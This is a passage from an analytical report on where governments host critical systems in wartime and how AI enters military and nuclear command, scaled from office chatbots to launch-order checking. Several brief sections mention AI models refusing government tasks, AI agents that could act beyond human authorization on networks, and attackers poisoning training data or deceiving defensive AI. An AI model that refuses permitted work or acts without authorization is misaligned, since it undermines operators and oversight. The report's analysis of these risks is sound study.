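After the second strike, a stock analyst said Yandex could shift some of the load to its other centers, but only if the attacks stopped. The third strike came that weekend. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) also describes a small dating-app company that could not reach its backup database because the backup was in Yandex's cloud too. Repairs could take up to six months, according to a Russian press report cited in Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026).

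### Where a government can put its systems

A government that fears attack has four broad options, and it can use different ones for different work.

| Option | Gain | New dependence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One protected state-run site | Guards, air defenses and skilled staff are all in one place | The building, and the power and cables that serve it | One successful attack stops everything |
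| Several state-run sites | Work continues after the loss of a site | Links between the sites, spare capacity, current copies | An enemy hits them in turn, or an intruder gets in at the weakest |
| Commercial cloud across regions | Large spare capacity, some of it far from the fighting | The company and its software | The company withdraws its service, becomes a target or spreads a software fault |
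| Copies held abroad | Data survives even if the enemy can reach the whole country | The host country's consent and laws, and international cables | The copy survives, but nobody at home can reach it or run it |

The main argument for using one site is the cost of protection. Fences, guards and cameras at ordinary data centers are meant to stop intruders and don't protect against missiles. Air defenses or an underground building would help but are expensive, and a government with one site pays for them only once. The UAE seems to be considering both fortifying its data centers and dispersing them. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have hinted at underground data centers, and EnterpriseAM, citing Reuters, writes that the country may spread a planned AI campus across several places.

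A single site is better than several for keeping data secret. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance each year of breaking into any given site, and every site holds a full copy of the data. With one site the chance of a theft is 10%, and with four independent sites it is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). But if an attack has an independent 10% chance of destroying each site, the chance of losing all four is 0.01%. Extra copies protect against destruction but make theft more likely, so a government has to decide which it fears more for each kind of data.

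Several state-run sites would have coped better than one with the fire in Daejeon, but sites in one country are often within range of the same enemy. Yandex had this problem, which Russian military bloggers blamed on a 2019 "sovereign internet" law that they said makes it hard for such companies to build backups abroad, though Infobae's account of their complaint is third-hand. A government that runs its own sites can also keep military work separate from civilian work, as South Korea did by building a separate defense data center. North Korean attackers got into that center in 2017, but the separation protected civilian services, which Just Security notes were not affected.

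Commercial cloud probably gives a government more computing power than it could build itself. Israel has defended its use of large technology companies by saying that state-run centers alone could not supply the storage and advanced processors it needs. But a supplier can stop a military system without any enemy attack. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud services. Distance between data centers also does not protect against every fault. Chan notes that earlier AWS software failures caused outages around the world, while the damage from the drones stayed local. Governments may also not know how exposed they are, since RUSI finds that most states lack a detailed picture of which critical services depend on which cloud centers.

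Ukraine is the best wartime example of holding data with foreign companies. AWS stores more than 15 petabytes for over 60 Ukrainian government bodies, according to Infobae, and Ukraine has kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack. RUSI cites Ukraine and Estonia's "data embassy", which keeps copies of state data in another country, as evidence that hosting abroad can give resilience that a single territory cannot. It also asks whether this will remain true if enemies target the companies themselves. UNIDIR adds that an enemy might be tempted to attack a neutral country that holds military data, which would widen the war.

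None of these cases involved nuclear command. Copies abroad are well suited to land registers and tax records, for which preservation matters more than access within minutes. They are poorly suited to authenticating a nuclear order, which could then depend on an undersea cable, a foreign court or a company's terms of service. The practical choice for such work is between one state-run site and several. The Yandex strikes suggest that several are better, provided that they have enough spare capacity and the enemy cannot reach them all.

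### The entanglement argument

When armed forces use a civilian data center, it can become a lawful target. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building then counts as military, and that an attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that loss. Under either view, sharing a building with armed forces puts civilian users in more danger.

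The same problem is more serious with nuclear work. Entanglement is the sharing of systems between nuclear and non-nuclear missions, so that harm to one touches the other. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that a state could interpret a cyberattack on its conventional command systems as a danger to its nuclear arsenal if it had integrated the two, as he says the Pentagon plans to do. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. He makes the point in a sentence, but it depends on several premises:

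1. A data center serves both ordinary military operations and nuclear command.
2. In a conventional war, the enemy has good reason to attack it for its ordinary work.
3. The attack also interrupts nuclear warning or communications.
4. The owner cannot quickly tell which work the enemy meant to stop.
5. The owner fears that a nuclear attack may follow, or that it is losing the ability to answer one, and responds accordingly.

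If all five hold, an enemy who wanted only a conventional war could set off a nuclear one.

The public evidence that nuclear and ordinary work share data centers is indirect. Shanahan says the line between nuclear systems and the many others that feed them is blurred. Kimball quotes a commander of US nuclear forces who in 2024 saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Neither source identifies a shared data center.

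The events of 2026 make it easier to believe that an enemy would attack such a center because of its ordinary work. Iran hit three commercial centers that year, very likely without knowing what they held. The owner has some control over whether an attack would interrupt nuclear work, because leaders lose little or nothing if another site takes over at once.

The Bahrain dispute supports the premise about unclear intentions. Analysts had the company's damage report and an Iranian statement, but they could not agree on what the drone was meant to hit. A government under attack would have better intelligence but far less time. Cyberattacks are even harder to interpret, because a defender who finds an intruder in a network may not know whether the intruder came to copy files or shut the system down.

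The last premise is the weakest. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 put American nuclear forces on higher alert, but nobody launched. A leader who loses a data center several weeks into a conventional war also has an obvious non-nuclear explanation. The fear would be more reasonable in a country that relies on launch on warning, or one whose arsenal is small enough for an enemy to destroy in a first strike. Kimball gives no example of a state mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one, so the argument establishes a danger without showing how likely it is, though even a small chance of nuclear use matters a great deal.

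Cost is one of several objections to the obvious remedy, which is to keep nuclear work in separate centers. A separate center needs its own machines, power and staff, as well as its own standby center. The same money could instead pay for a second copy of a shared system, which might do more to keep nuclear command working. South Korea struggled to fund duplicate systems even for ordinary services.

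Separating nuclear systems from others may also reveal which building handles nuclear orders. An enemy planning a first strike would want that information, and a shared building reveals less. But an enemy who wants to avoid nuclear war needs the same information to leave that building alone. How serious this objection is depends on which enemy a government expects to face. The objection is also one reason for the interest in agreements not to attack nuclear command systems at all, since such agreements need not name any building.

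Some planners might prefer sharing, on the theory that enemies will hesitate to attack a center if they think the attack could start a nuclear war. This would deter enemies only if they knew the center was shared, and governments have strong reasons to keep that secret.

Duplicating nuclear work across several data centers makes an attack more likely to hit some of it but much less likely to stop it. Suppose a country has ten military data centers and an enemy destroys three at random. If the nuclear work runs in only one of them, alongside other work, there is a 30% chance that the attack stops it. If it is duplicated across three, the chance that the attack hits at least one of them rises to 71%, but the chance of losing all three falls below 1%. A real enemy would not choose at random, but the trade-off would remain. Dispersal is therefore safer only if leaders respond to what they have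 actually lost and do not treat any hit on a shared center as the start of a nuclear attack.

Moving the nuclear work to three separate centers could bring both figures close to zero, but only if those centers shared no power, cables or software with the other ten, and the enemy could distinguish them from the others and wanted to spare them.

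## What it means to place an AI system inside

Officials and journalists often describe AI as going "inside" military networks, but the word covers very different arrangements. It could mean an office chatbot that shares a building with a warning system and never exchanges data with it, or a program that checks launch orders and forwards them to the forces. The scale below ranks six arrangements by how directly a fault in the AI system could affect command.

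| Step | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in the same building, on a separate network | An office chatbot in a room next to a command system (hypothetical) |
| 2 | Runs on the classified network | Tools that help officials classify secret documents |
| 3 | Reads live command data | Tools that track missile and space threats |
| 4 | Recommends | Software that suggests targets |
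| 5 | Acts through tools | Agents that defend an army's networks |
| 6 | Sits on the path that carries out an order | A program that checks and forwards launch orders (hypothetical) |

A system's step is the highest one that describes it, even if some of the lower ones do not. For example, a program may act on a network without recommending anything to a commander. Steps 2 to 6 assume a classified network, or another network that command depends on. A system can also be at different steps for different functions. The same software might recommend targets in a conventional war (step 4) but only store documents for nuclear planning (step 2).

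### What can newly go wrong at each step

At step 1, the AI system's output cannot reach command directly, so the new risks are physical. Computers for AI need a lot of power and cooling, and a fault in their equipment could stop a command system in the next room, much as the Daejeon fire stopped systems it had not damaged. AI computers may also give an enemy another reason to attack the building.

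An AI system on the classified network (step 2) can expose secrets. In October 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of AI tools that help officials classify and declassify documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, the tools will become the department's only authoritative reference for original classification decisions. One bad rule could then cause many documents to be wrongly released or withheld at once.

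A model can also work out secrets that nobody has written down. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, which sells security software. An armed force gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone then asks it which units will probably have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of weaknesses that no single document contained, and a tool that classifies documents one at a time would have no basis for restricting it.

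Once a system reads live data (step 3), an enemy can influence it without breaking into the network, by showing the sensors something misleading. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. The Pentagon is now seeking AI tools that would track missile and space threats by combining several sources, including classified intelligence reports. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 each came from a single fault. If a model had merged the bad data with intelligence reports, officers would probably have taken longer to find the fault.

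At step 4 the software offers a commander an answer as well as a picture. The nearest public example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir and used by American forces in the 2026 war against Iran. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China, puts the campaign at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, citing the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. Stanley said AI tools had helped forces combine data and decide faster, which might describe only step 3. *Drawing the Line* concludes that AI has moved into generating targets, so placing Maven at step 4 depends partly on that interpretation.

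When software lists a commander's options, the new danger is that it leaves one out and the commander never considers it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes this more likely. A recommendation gives officers a conclusion, whereas with a misleading display they would have to draw their own, and some might doubt what it showed.

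At step 5, a mistake can change the system before anyone has read about it. An AI agent takes actions through software tools as well as returning text. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the US Army's cyber command, said in October 2026 that his staff were building a workforce of agents for the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that all of this work currently has a human in the loop, meaning the agents cannot take the specified actions without a person's authorization. It is unclear whether the agents work on classified parts of the network.

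Eubank also wants to loosen those limits gradually. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, he said that no agent had yet strayed and that the Army was still deciding which responses to an attack to let agents carry out. The Army already has an AI monitoring platform that an official credited with detecting malicious activity about 90% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. An analyst might lose a few minutes checking a false alarm, but an agent that acts on one might disconnect a server that officers need.

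At step 6, the AI system's output is part of the order. Suppose a program checks that a launch order is genuine and passes it on. If it rejects a valid order, it breaks the "always" half of the always/never rule, and if it accepts a false one, it breaks the "never" half. An agent at step 5 could also damage a communications link, but commanders might still send the order by another route. If every route runs through the same checking program, commanders can't get around a wrongful rejection by switching routes.

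AI-generated information can also reach nuclear planners without any technical connection to their systems. A language model on an ordinary intelligence network might summarise some reports, an analyst might copy a sentence into an assessment, and a nuclear planner might read the assessment without knowing that software wrote part of it. For this reason, Shanahan considers language models an underestimated risk, and a more immediate one than their distance from nuclear systems suggests. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A list of the AI systems connected to nuclear command would not show this kind of influence.

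### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, two tiers in the department's system for deciding which cloud services may hold which data. Level 6 is for data classified up to secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes level 7 as the strictest tier, for top secret and other highly sensitive information.

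The announcement gives three purposes, which belong at different steps. "Data synthesis" could mean summarising stored reports, which is step 2. Better "situational understanding" would usually require current information, which is step 3. The third, to "augment warfighter decision-making", could include recommendations and so reach step 4. The department allows "lawful operational use" and does not mention nuclear forces as either a use or an exception.

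Much less is known about what the companies have installed. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorization to work on classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* gives no date for when the models would become available there. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected much of the benefit to come from using the models for paperwork such as forms, briefing papers and talking points. If she is right, most of the early use will be at step 2.

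The Pentagon's best-known AI project is mostly outside the scale. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model, gives staff access to commercial AI for data up to Impact Level 5, the highest tier for unclassified information. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used it and set up hundreds of thousands of agents. By July, it had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) notes that the department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work.

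An agent on GenAI.mil may act through tools, but because it runs on an unclassified network, it is at step 1 at most, and only if it shares a building with a command system. The user count therefore shows how quickly military staff have taken up AI, but it is very weak evidence of AI's role in command. This may change. A Pentagon official told Federal News Network that the department intended to extend GenAI.mil to levels 6 and 7. Staff who have used a chatbot on ordinary documents for a year will probably expect it to do the same work with secret ones.

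### Three statements about nuclear command

Public statements about AI in American nuclear command seem to contradict each other. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 decision-making. In March 2026, Richard Correll, commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Kimball quotes him as saying they help the command analyse and interpret vast streams of data. In June, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other plans for AI.

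The three statements are compatible if most of Strategic Command's AI is at steps 2 and 3. Analysing data requires only those steps, and Correll did not claim that AI recommended nuclear options or carried out orders. Shanahan was writing only about the formal nuclear systems and procedures, and in the same article he called indirect integration through neighbouring systems "all but certain". Scharre and Depp were describing priorities, and an organization can rely on AI every day for intelligence work while the Pentagon as a whole spends most of its effort elsewhere.

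The fit is not perfect, because planning and situation monitoring are two of the five functions of NC2. If AI is integral to a nuclear command's analysis, it very likely supports at least one of them. Whether that counts as "direct" integration depends on where one draws the line between a nuclear function and the analysis behind it. Shanahan also quotes Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, who said in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority, which is closer to step 4. Shanahan still saw no evidence of intended direct integration, so he evidently did not count all decision support (software that sorts, summarises or recommends, but leaves the decision to a person) as direct integration.

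Scharre and Depp also mention using AI for cybersecurity within NC3 itself. Its place on the scale depends on the design. A tool that watches network traffic and warns an operator would be at step 3. One that could block suspicious traffic would be at step 5, or at step 6 if the traffic it could block included orders. A government could therefore put AI on the path of a nuclear order without deciding to, because officials would have approved it as a security product.

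Most likely, American nuclear command used AI at steps 2 and 3 in 2026, with some decision support that approached step 4, and no public evidence put it at step 6. This is an inference from a few sentences by officials and analysts. Shanahan's finding is also the oldest of the three, and he expected AI to enter NC3 systems within the next decade.

### What other nuclear-armed states have disclosed

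Other governments have disclosed mostly principles. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements on human control from seven nuclear-armed states but none from Israel or North Korea.

China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. India has said that nuclear decisions will stay under human control, and Pakistan supports the same principle.

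These commitments only address who decides, so all of them are compatible with AI that reads live warning data (step 3), and most with AI that recommends a response (step 4), provided that a person makes the decision. Britain came closest to acknowledging this when it promised in 2022 to maintain political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording allows for AI in such systems without confirming that any is there.

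China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists strategic early warning and command and control among the capabilities China is improving, according to the Arms Control Association. This is another hint of AI use, since both are obvious places for it, but a country can improve its radars and communications without AI. Outsiders therefore have to judge these states largely by their promises. For the United States, they at least have the Pentagon's announcements and testimony to Congress.

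### The supplier as a single point of failure

From step 2 upward, command may come to depend on the company that makes the model, and for a while the Pentagon depended on just one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose kind, on classified government networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, records that claim. According to DefenseScoop, Anthropic was also the only one of the first GenAI.mil partners with models in the Pentagon's classified work, through a partnership with Palantir.

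The arrangement broke down over contract terms. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

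Anthropic says that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. It also says that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that a supplier may set broad limits on what it sells.

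The Pentagon holds that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it also feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those terms, as he described them, are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. A ban on all battlefield management would exclude Claude from most of steps 3 to 5.

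Courts have split on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk because Hegseth used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order still lets the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposes, and the court had not decided by 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

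In the appeals case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on the company's training of the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals by Claude to do government tasks, which Anthropic had later resolved. A copy already running on a classified network would therefore probably keep working for some time after a dispute with the company. The customer would lose repairs and new versions first. Refusals are harder to plan for because the tendency to refuse is already in the installed copy, and staff may discover it only when they need an answer.

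The customer ended the supply in this dispute, but even then it could not do so quickly. President Trump allowed six months for the change. Michael was "pretty confident" that this was enough, but Federal News Network reported that military users were slow to give Claude up because many officials thought it was better than its competitors. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed. Six months is nearly twice as long as the last systems at Daejeon took to recover, but Claude kept running during that time, so the change is more like a planned move than recovery from a fire.

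Michael concluded in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The department's answer is to sign up many suppliers, with both proprietary and open-source models, and to build systems that do not tie it to any of them. This is a sensible response to the risk that one company withdraws or its model refuses a task. Open models help further because the government can keep and run its own copy whatever the developer decides. Kahn adds that people who can compare several models will learn sooner that models do not all work the same way.

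But the eight contracts do not provide eight replacement models. Michael described two of the companies, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as infrastructure companies. The models may also share chips, cloud services, a systems integrator such as Palantir, or errors learned from similar training data, and any of these could lead to a common-cause failure. A second model, like a second data center, is useful only if staff have connected it to the same data, tested it on the same work and practised switching to it.

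As Fudan University's analysts argue, having many suppliers also weakens each company's limits on how its AI is used, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. Under Google's classified contract, as reported by Reuters, the company's AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Google has no power to veto lawful government decisions. For the Pentagon, having many suppliers removes a point of failure, but anyone who regards company limits as a useful check on military AI will see it as the loss of a safeguard.

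Excluding a supplier also has drawbacks. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation could deprive the government of advanced AI and discourage developers from adding safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

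The loss of a supplier matters more at each step of the scale. If a model that drafts secret briefing papers disappears, officers can write the papers themselves and lose some hours. A command that has cut its analysts because a model now reads the live data can't hire and train new ones during a crisis. At step 6, orders would stop if the model disappeared, so a government that put one there would need another way to send them.

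## The security case for using AI in command systems

Serving and former American officials have made most of the public case for accepting these risks. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Air Force and Space Force officers told a conference that AI had to be part of the next generation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and promised that a person would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the slogan "no AI in NC3" was "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning, and would reserve for the president only the decision to use the weapons.

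Officials have several reasons for using AI in command systems, and some are much better than others. For example, an officer could be right that software should predict when a radio will fail but wrong that it should choose how to send an order.

### Too much data, too little time

The most common argument is that staff cannot read all the warning data in the time available, so AI could give leaders more time or fewer false alarms. This assumes that reading the data is the slowest step, that software can do it at least as accurately as staff can, and that leaders will use the time saved to think.

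Hays estimates that an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Some regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic attacks would give only a few minutes. In that time, staff hold a series of conferences, first to assess the warning and then to coordinate a response. Suppose a warning arrives 25 minutes before impact and staff need eight minutes to establish that it is real. If software cut that to three, the president would have up to 22 minutes left instead of 17. Hays thinks well-designed AI could save time in this way by making the data clearer, and that the extra time could let more advisers take part.

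In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, said that if a president asked for a plan, he would like to return with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours". He wanted AI to speed up intelligence reports and checks on the status of his forces.

The best evidence for this argument is that simpler software has done similar work for decades. Hays recounts that early American warning radars automatically filtered cluttered signals, a task too difficult for unaided operators. By the 1970s, warning satellites could automatically pick out a missile's exhaust. The United States already uses "classic" AI, which follows human-written rules, to combine warning data from several command centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report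 on a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists. This record shows that software can sort sensor data, but not that newer AI, which learns patterns from examples, would produce better warnings or give a president more time.

Newer AI also has few examples to learn from. Test flights and space launches show what a missile looks like as it takes off, but very little data exists on nuclear war, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*. They also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

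Combining data can remove a safeguard. Hays wants independent sensors to corroborate each other. Suppose a radar and a satellite each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But suppose a single program interprets both feeds, and on one day in 10,000 it mistakes harmless data from both for an attack. Officers will see a "confirmed" false alarm about every 27 years. The program might well reduce false alarms from each sensor, but it would introduce a common-cause failure. Separate software for each sensor would avoid most of that risk.

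Faster analysis may not give leaders more time to think, either. Some participants in the workshop worried that it would encourage leaders to decide sooner and so speed up the conflict. In a slow crisis, a president might have second thoughts during the two hours that Cotton wants to save. Participants noted that governments could gain time in other ways, and that nobody had compared AI with the alternatives. For example, a government prepared to ride out an attack before responding would gain far more than five minutes, although its forces and communications would have to survive.

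### Finding intruders and faults

AI could also help defend command networks. The United States is replacing analog NC3 equipment with digital systems, which can be faster and more resilient but are open to new kinds of cyberattack. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the conference that AI could identify trends in cybersecurity data and in adversaries' activity. The argument assumes that enemies will try to break in and that people cannot monitor such large networks well enough without help.

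Both assumptions are reasonable. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, in which officers, officials and academics played out a tense crisis. Many players who had a way into the enemy's NC3 network chose to use it. Attackers can also reach networks kept off the internet, as the United States and Israel did with Stuxnet at an Iranian nuclear facility. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected AI to make hackers more efficient, which would leave defenders without AI further behind.

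The main difficulty is that attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and its detection software catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless events. The software will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which only nine will be real. Analysts could work through such a list, perhaps with other software to rank it. An agent that blocked everything on the list would cut off about 1,000 legitimate connections a day, some of which might carry warnings or orders.

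The software is also another target for attack. Hays warns that an enemy could corrupt its training data or design inputs to deceive it. This risk matters less if the AI only adds alarms to those raised by existing defenses, because an intruder who deceives it must still get past those defenses. The security argument for using AI in this way is strong, at least for the newer digital systems. Workshop participants thought that much of the existing American system was too old to support AI.

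### Keeping a damaged system working

The argument most relevant to continuity is that AI could keep messages moving after an attack has destroyed part of the network. Major General Ty Neuman, director of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, told the conference that signals would be going "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and that no human operator could work out which path was safest. An operator who took ten seconds to check each of 100 paths would need nearly 17 minutes, longer than the shortest warning of an intercontinental attack.

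Hays gives AI a larger role. It could detect jamming, reroute messages and restore links faster than people can. After a nuclear strike, it could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate which forces had survived, and suggest ways to send messages through equipment that staff rarely use. Leaders would need this information whether they chose to continue the war or end it.

Neuman's example is less convincing for launch orders than for other traffic. Hays explains that the American system sends a launch order, a short coded message, over several protected paths at once, so nobody has to choose the best one. A conference between a president and advisers or a large file of damage reports takes up much more capacity, so choosing a good route for those would be useful.

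Neuman's argument for human control also conflicts with his case for AI. He wanted a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and he said that person's job was to make sure the transmitted data is "exactly right". But he argued for AI because operators could not tell which signals were compromised. Someone who cannot check the routes may not be able to check much of what the software does with them.

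Hays rates rerouting as a medium risk because the software might leave out people who should take part in a decision. He calls the result partial "de-facto devolution". Devolution is ordinarily a deliberate legal step, but if a program connects a deputy because the link to the defense secretary is too slow, the deputy may end up advising the president without anyone having decided on it. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the software choose how to route a message without letting it change who receives it.

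The software would also have to survive the attack. If it runs in a single data center, it can't route messages around the loss of that data center. Operators would need copies at several sites, each able to work alone with whatever data still reached it. They could rehearse this, but only for the kinds of damage they had anticipated.

### Maintenance, logistics and training

People who disagree about other parts of nuclear policy can often agree on using AI for maintenance. Software that predicts when an antenna will fail has plenty of real data to learn from. Engineers can compare its predictions with what breaks, and they usually have days to question a result. Rose told the conference that such predictions could help the military plan upgrades and avoid unexpected interruptions.

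The workshop's general rule was roughly that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exists and people can check the output. It is riskiest where the stakes are high and the other conditions are missing. Hays later published a broadly similar ranking of his own.

| Use | Risk, after the Federation of American Scientists workshop | Risk, after Hays |
|---|---|---|
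| Maintenance and logistics | Low, with likely benefits for safety | Low |
| Early warning | Low with rule-based AI | Low for monitoring sensors, high if opaque models assess threats and drive launch decisions |
| Communications | Rises with generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images | Medium if software reroutes messages |
| Planning and targeting | Higher | Medium for targeting and for allocating forces |
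| Decision support | Higher | Medium for sorting information, high if leaders under time pressure treat advice as authoritative |
| Launch without human authorization | Proposed as off limits | High |

These rankings are based on expert judgment, not accident statistics, and they are not fully independent because the Federation of American Scientists published both. The apparent disagreement over early warning arises mostly because participants had rule-based programs in mind, while Hays was worried about models whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

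Training is harder to classify. Hays gives a low rating to simulators in which AI imitates an adversary. The workshop report also describes AI as promising for training and war games, but warns that the risks are poorly understood. In a background paper for the workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, worried that language models would generate fictional nuclear crises, for lack of real ones, and then be trained on them. Officers who practised against such a model might learn to expect behaviour unlike a real adversary's.

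Even maintenance software carries risk. If every base uses the same model, one error could delay the same repair everywhere. Workshop participants also warned that people might start using a model's output for purposes its designers never intended. For example, a readiness estimate that a supply office produced to order spare parts could end up in a war plan. But engineers should have time to notice most of these problems before a crisis.

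### Falling behind rivals

Neuman told the conference that the military was "going to lose" if it ignored AI. In 2024, Cotton said that a command that couldn't use AI might as well move into a building with rotary phones.

This is a reason to put AI into nuclear command only if rivals gain something from AI in their own command systems and that gain harms a country that abstains. Public evidence of such a gain is thin. According to the workshop report, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI in nuclear systems, to their potential detriment. Each country can then take the other's precautions as evidence that its assumption is correct.

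It is also unclear how keeping AI out of command systems would do harm. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate, and a rival with faster planning software does not take that ability away. A rival that used AI to find submarines or mobile missiles might take it away, but the most direct response would be to hide those forces better, and AI in the defender's command system would not do that. The argument is much stronger for cyber defense, where defenders have to keep up with the attack.

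Hays expects China and Russia to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3 systems. He nevertheless advises the United States to value resilience above speed, partly because automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other in ways that leave people less time to respond. The matter may also be less urgent than Neuman suggests. Workshop participants saw the early stage of American modernization as a chance to decide where AI belongs before anyone installs it.

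### Perimeter and the American proposal

The officials all want a person to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Automated retaliation is a separate idea, and it has a Cold War precedent in the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Soviet officials switched the system on.
2. The system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
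3. If it detected an explosion, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still active.
4. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore still needed a surviving official to act before any missiles could launch. It resembled the devolution of authority in continuity planning, except that a machine determined when authority passed. Its two tests were not fully independent, since a single explosion, even an accidental one, might have both set off the sensors and cut the link.

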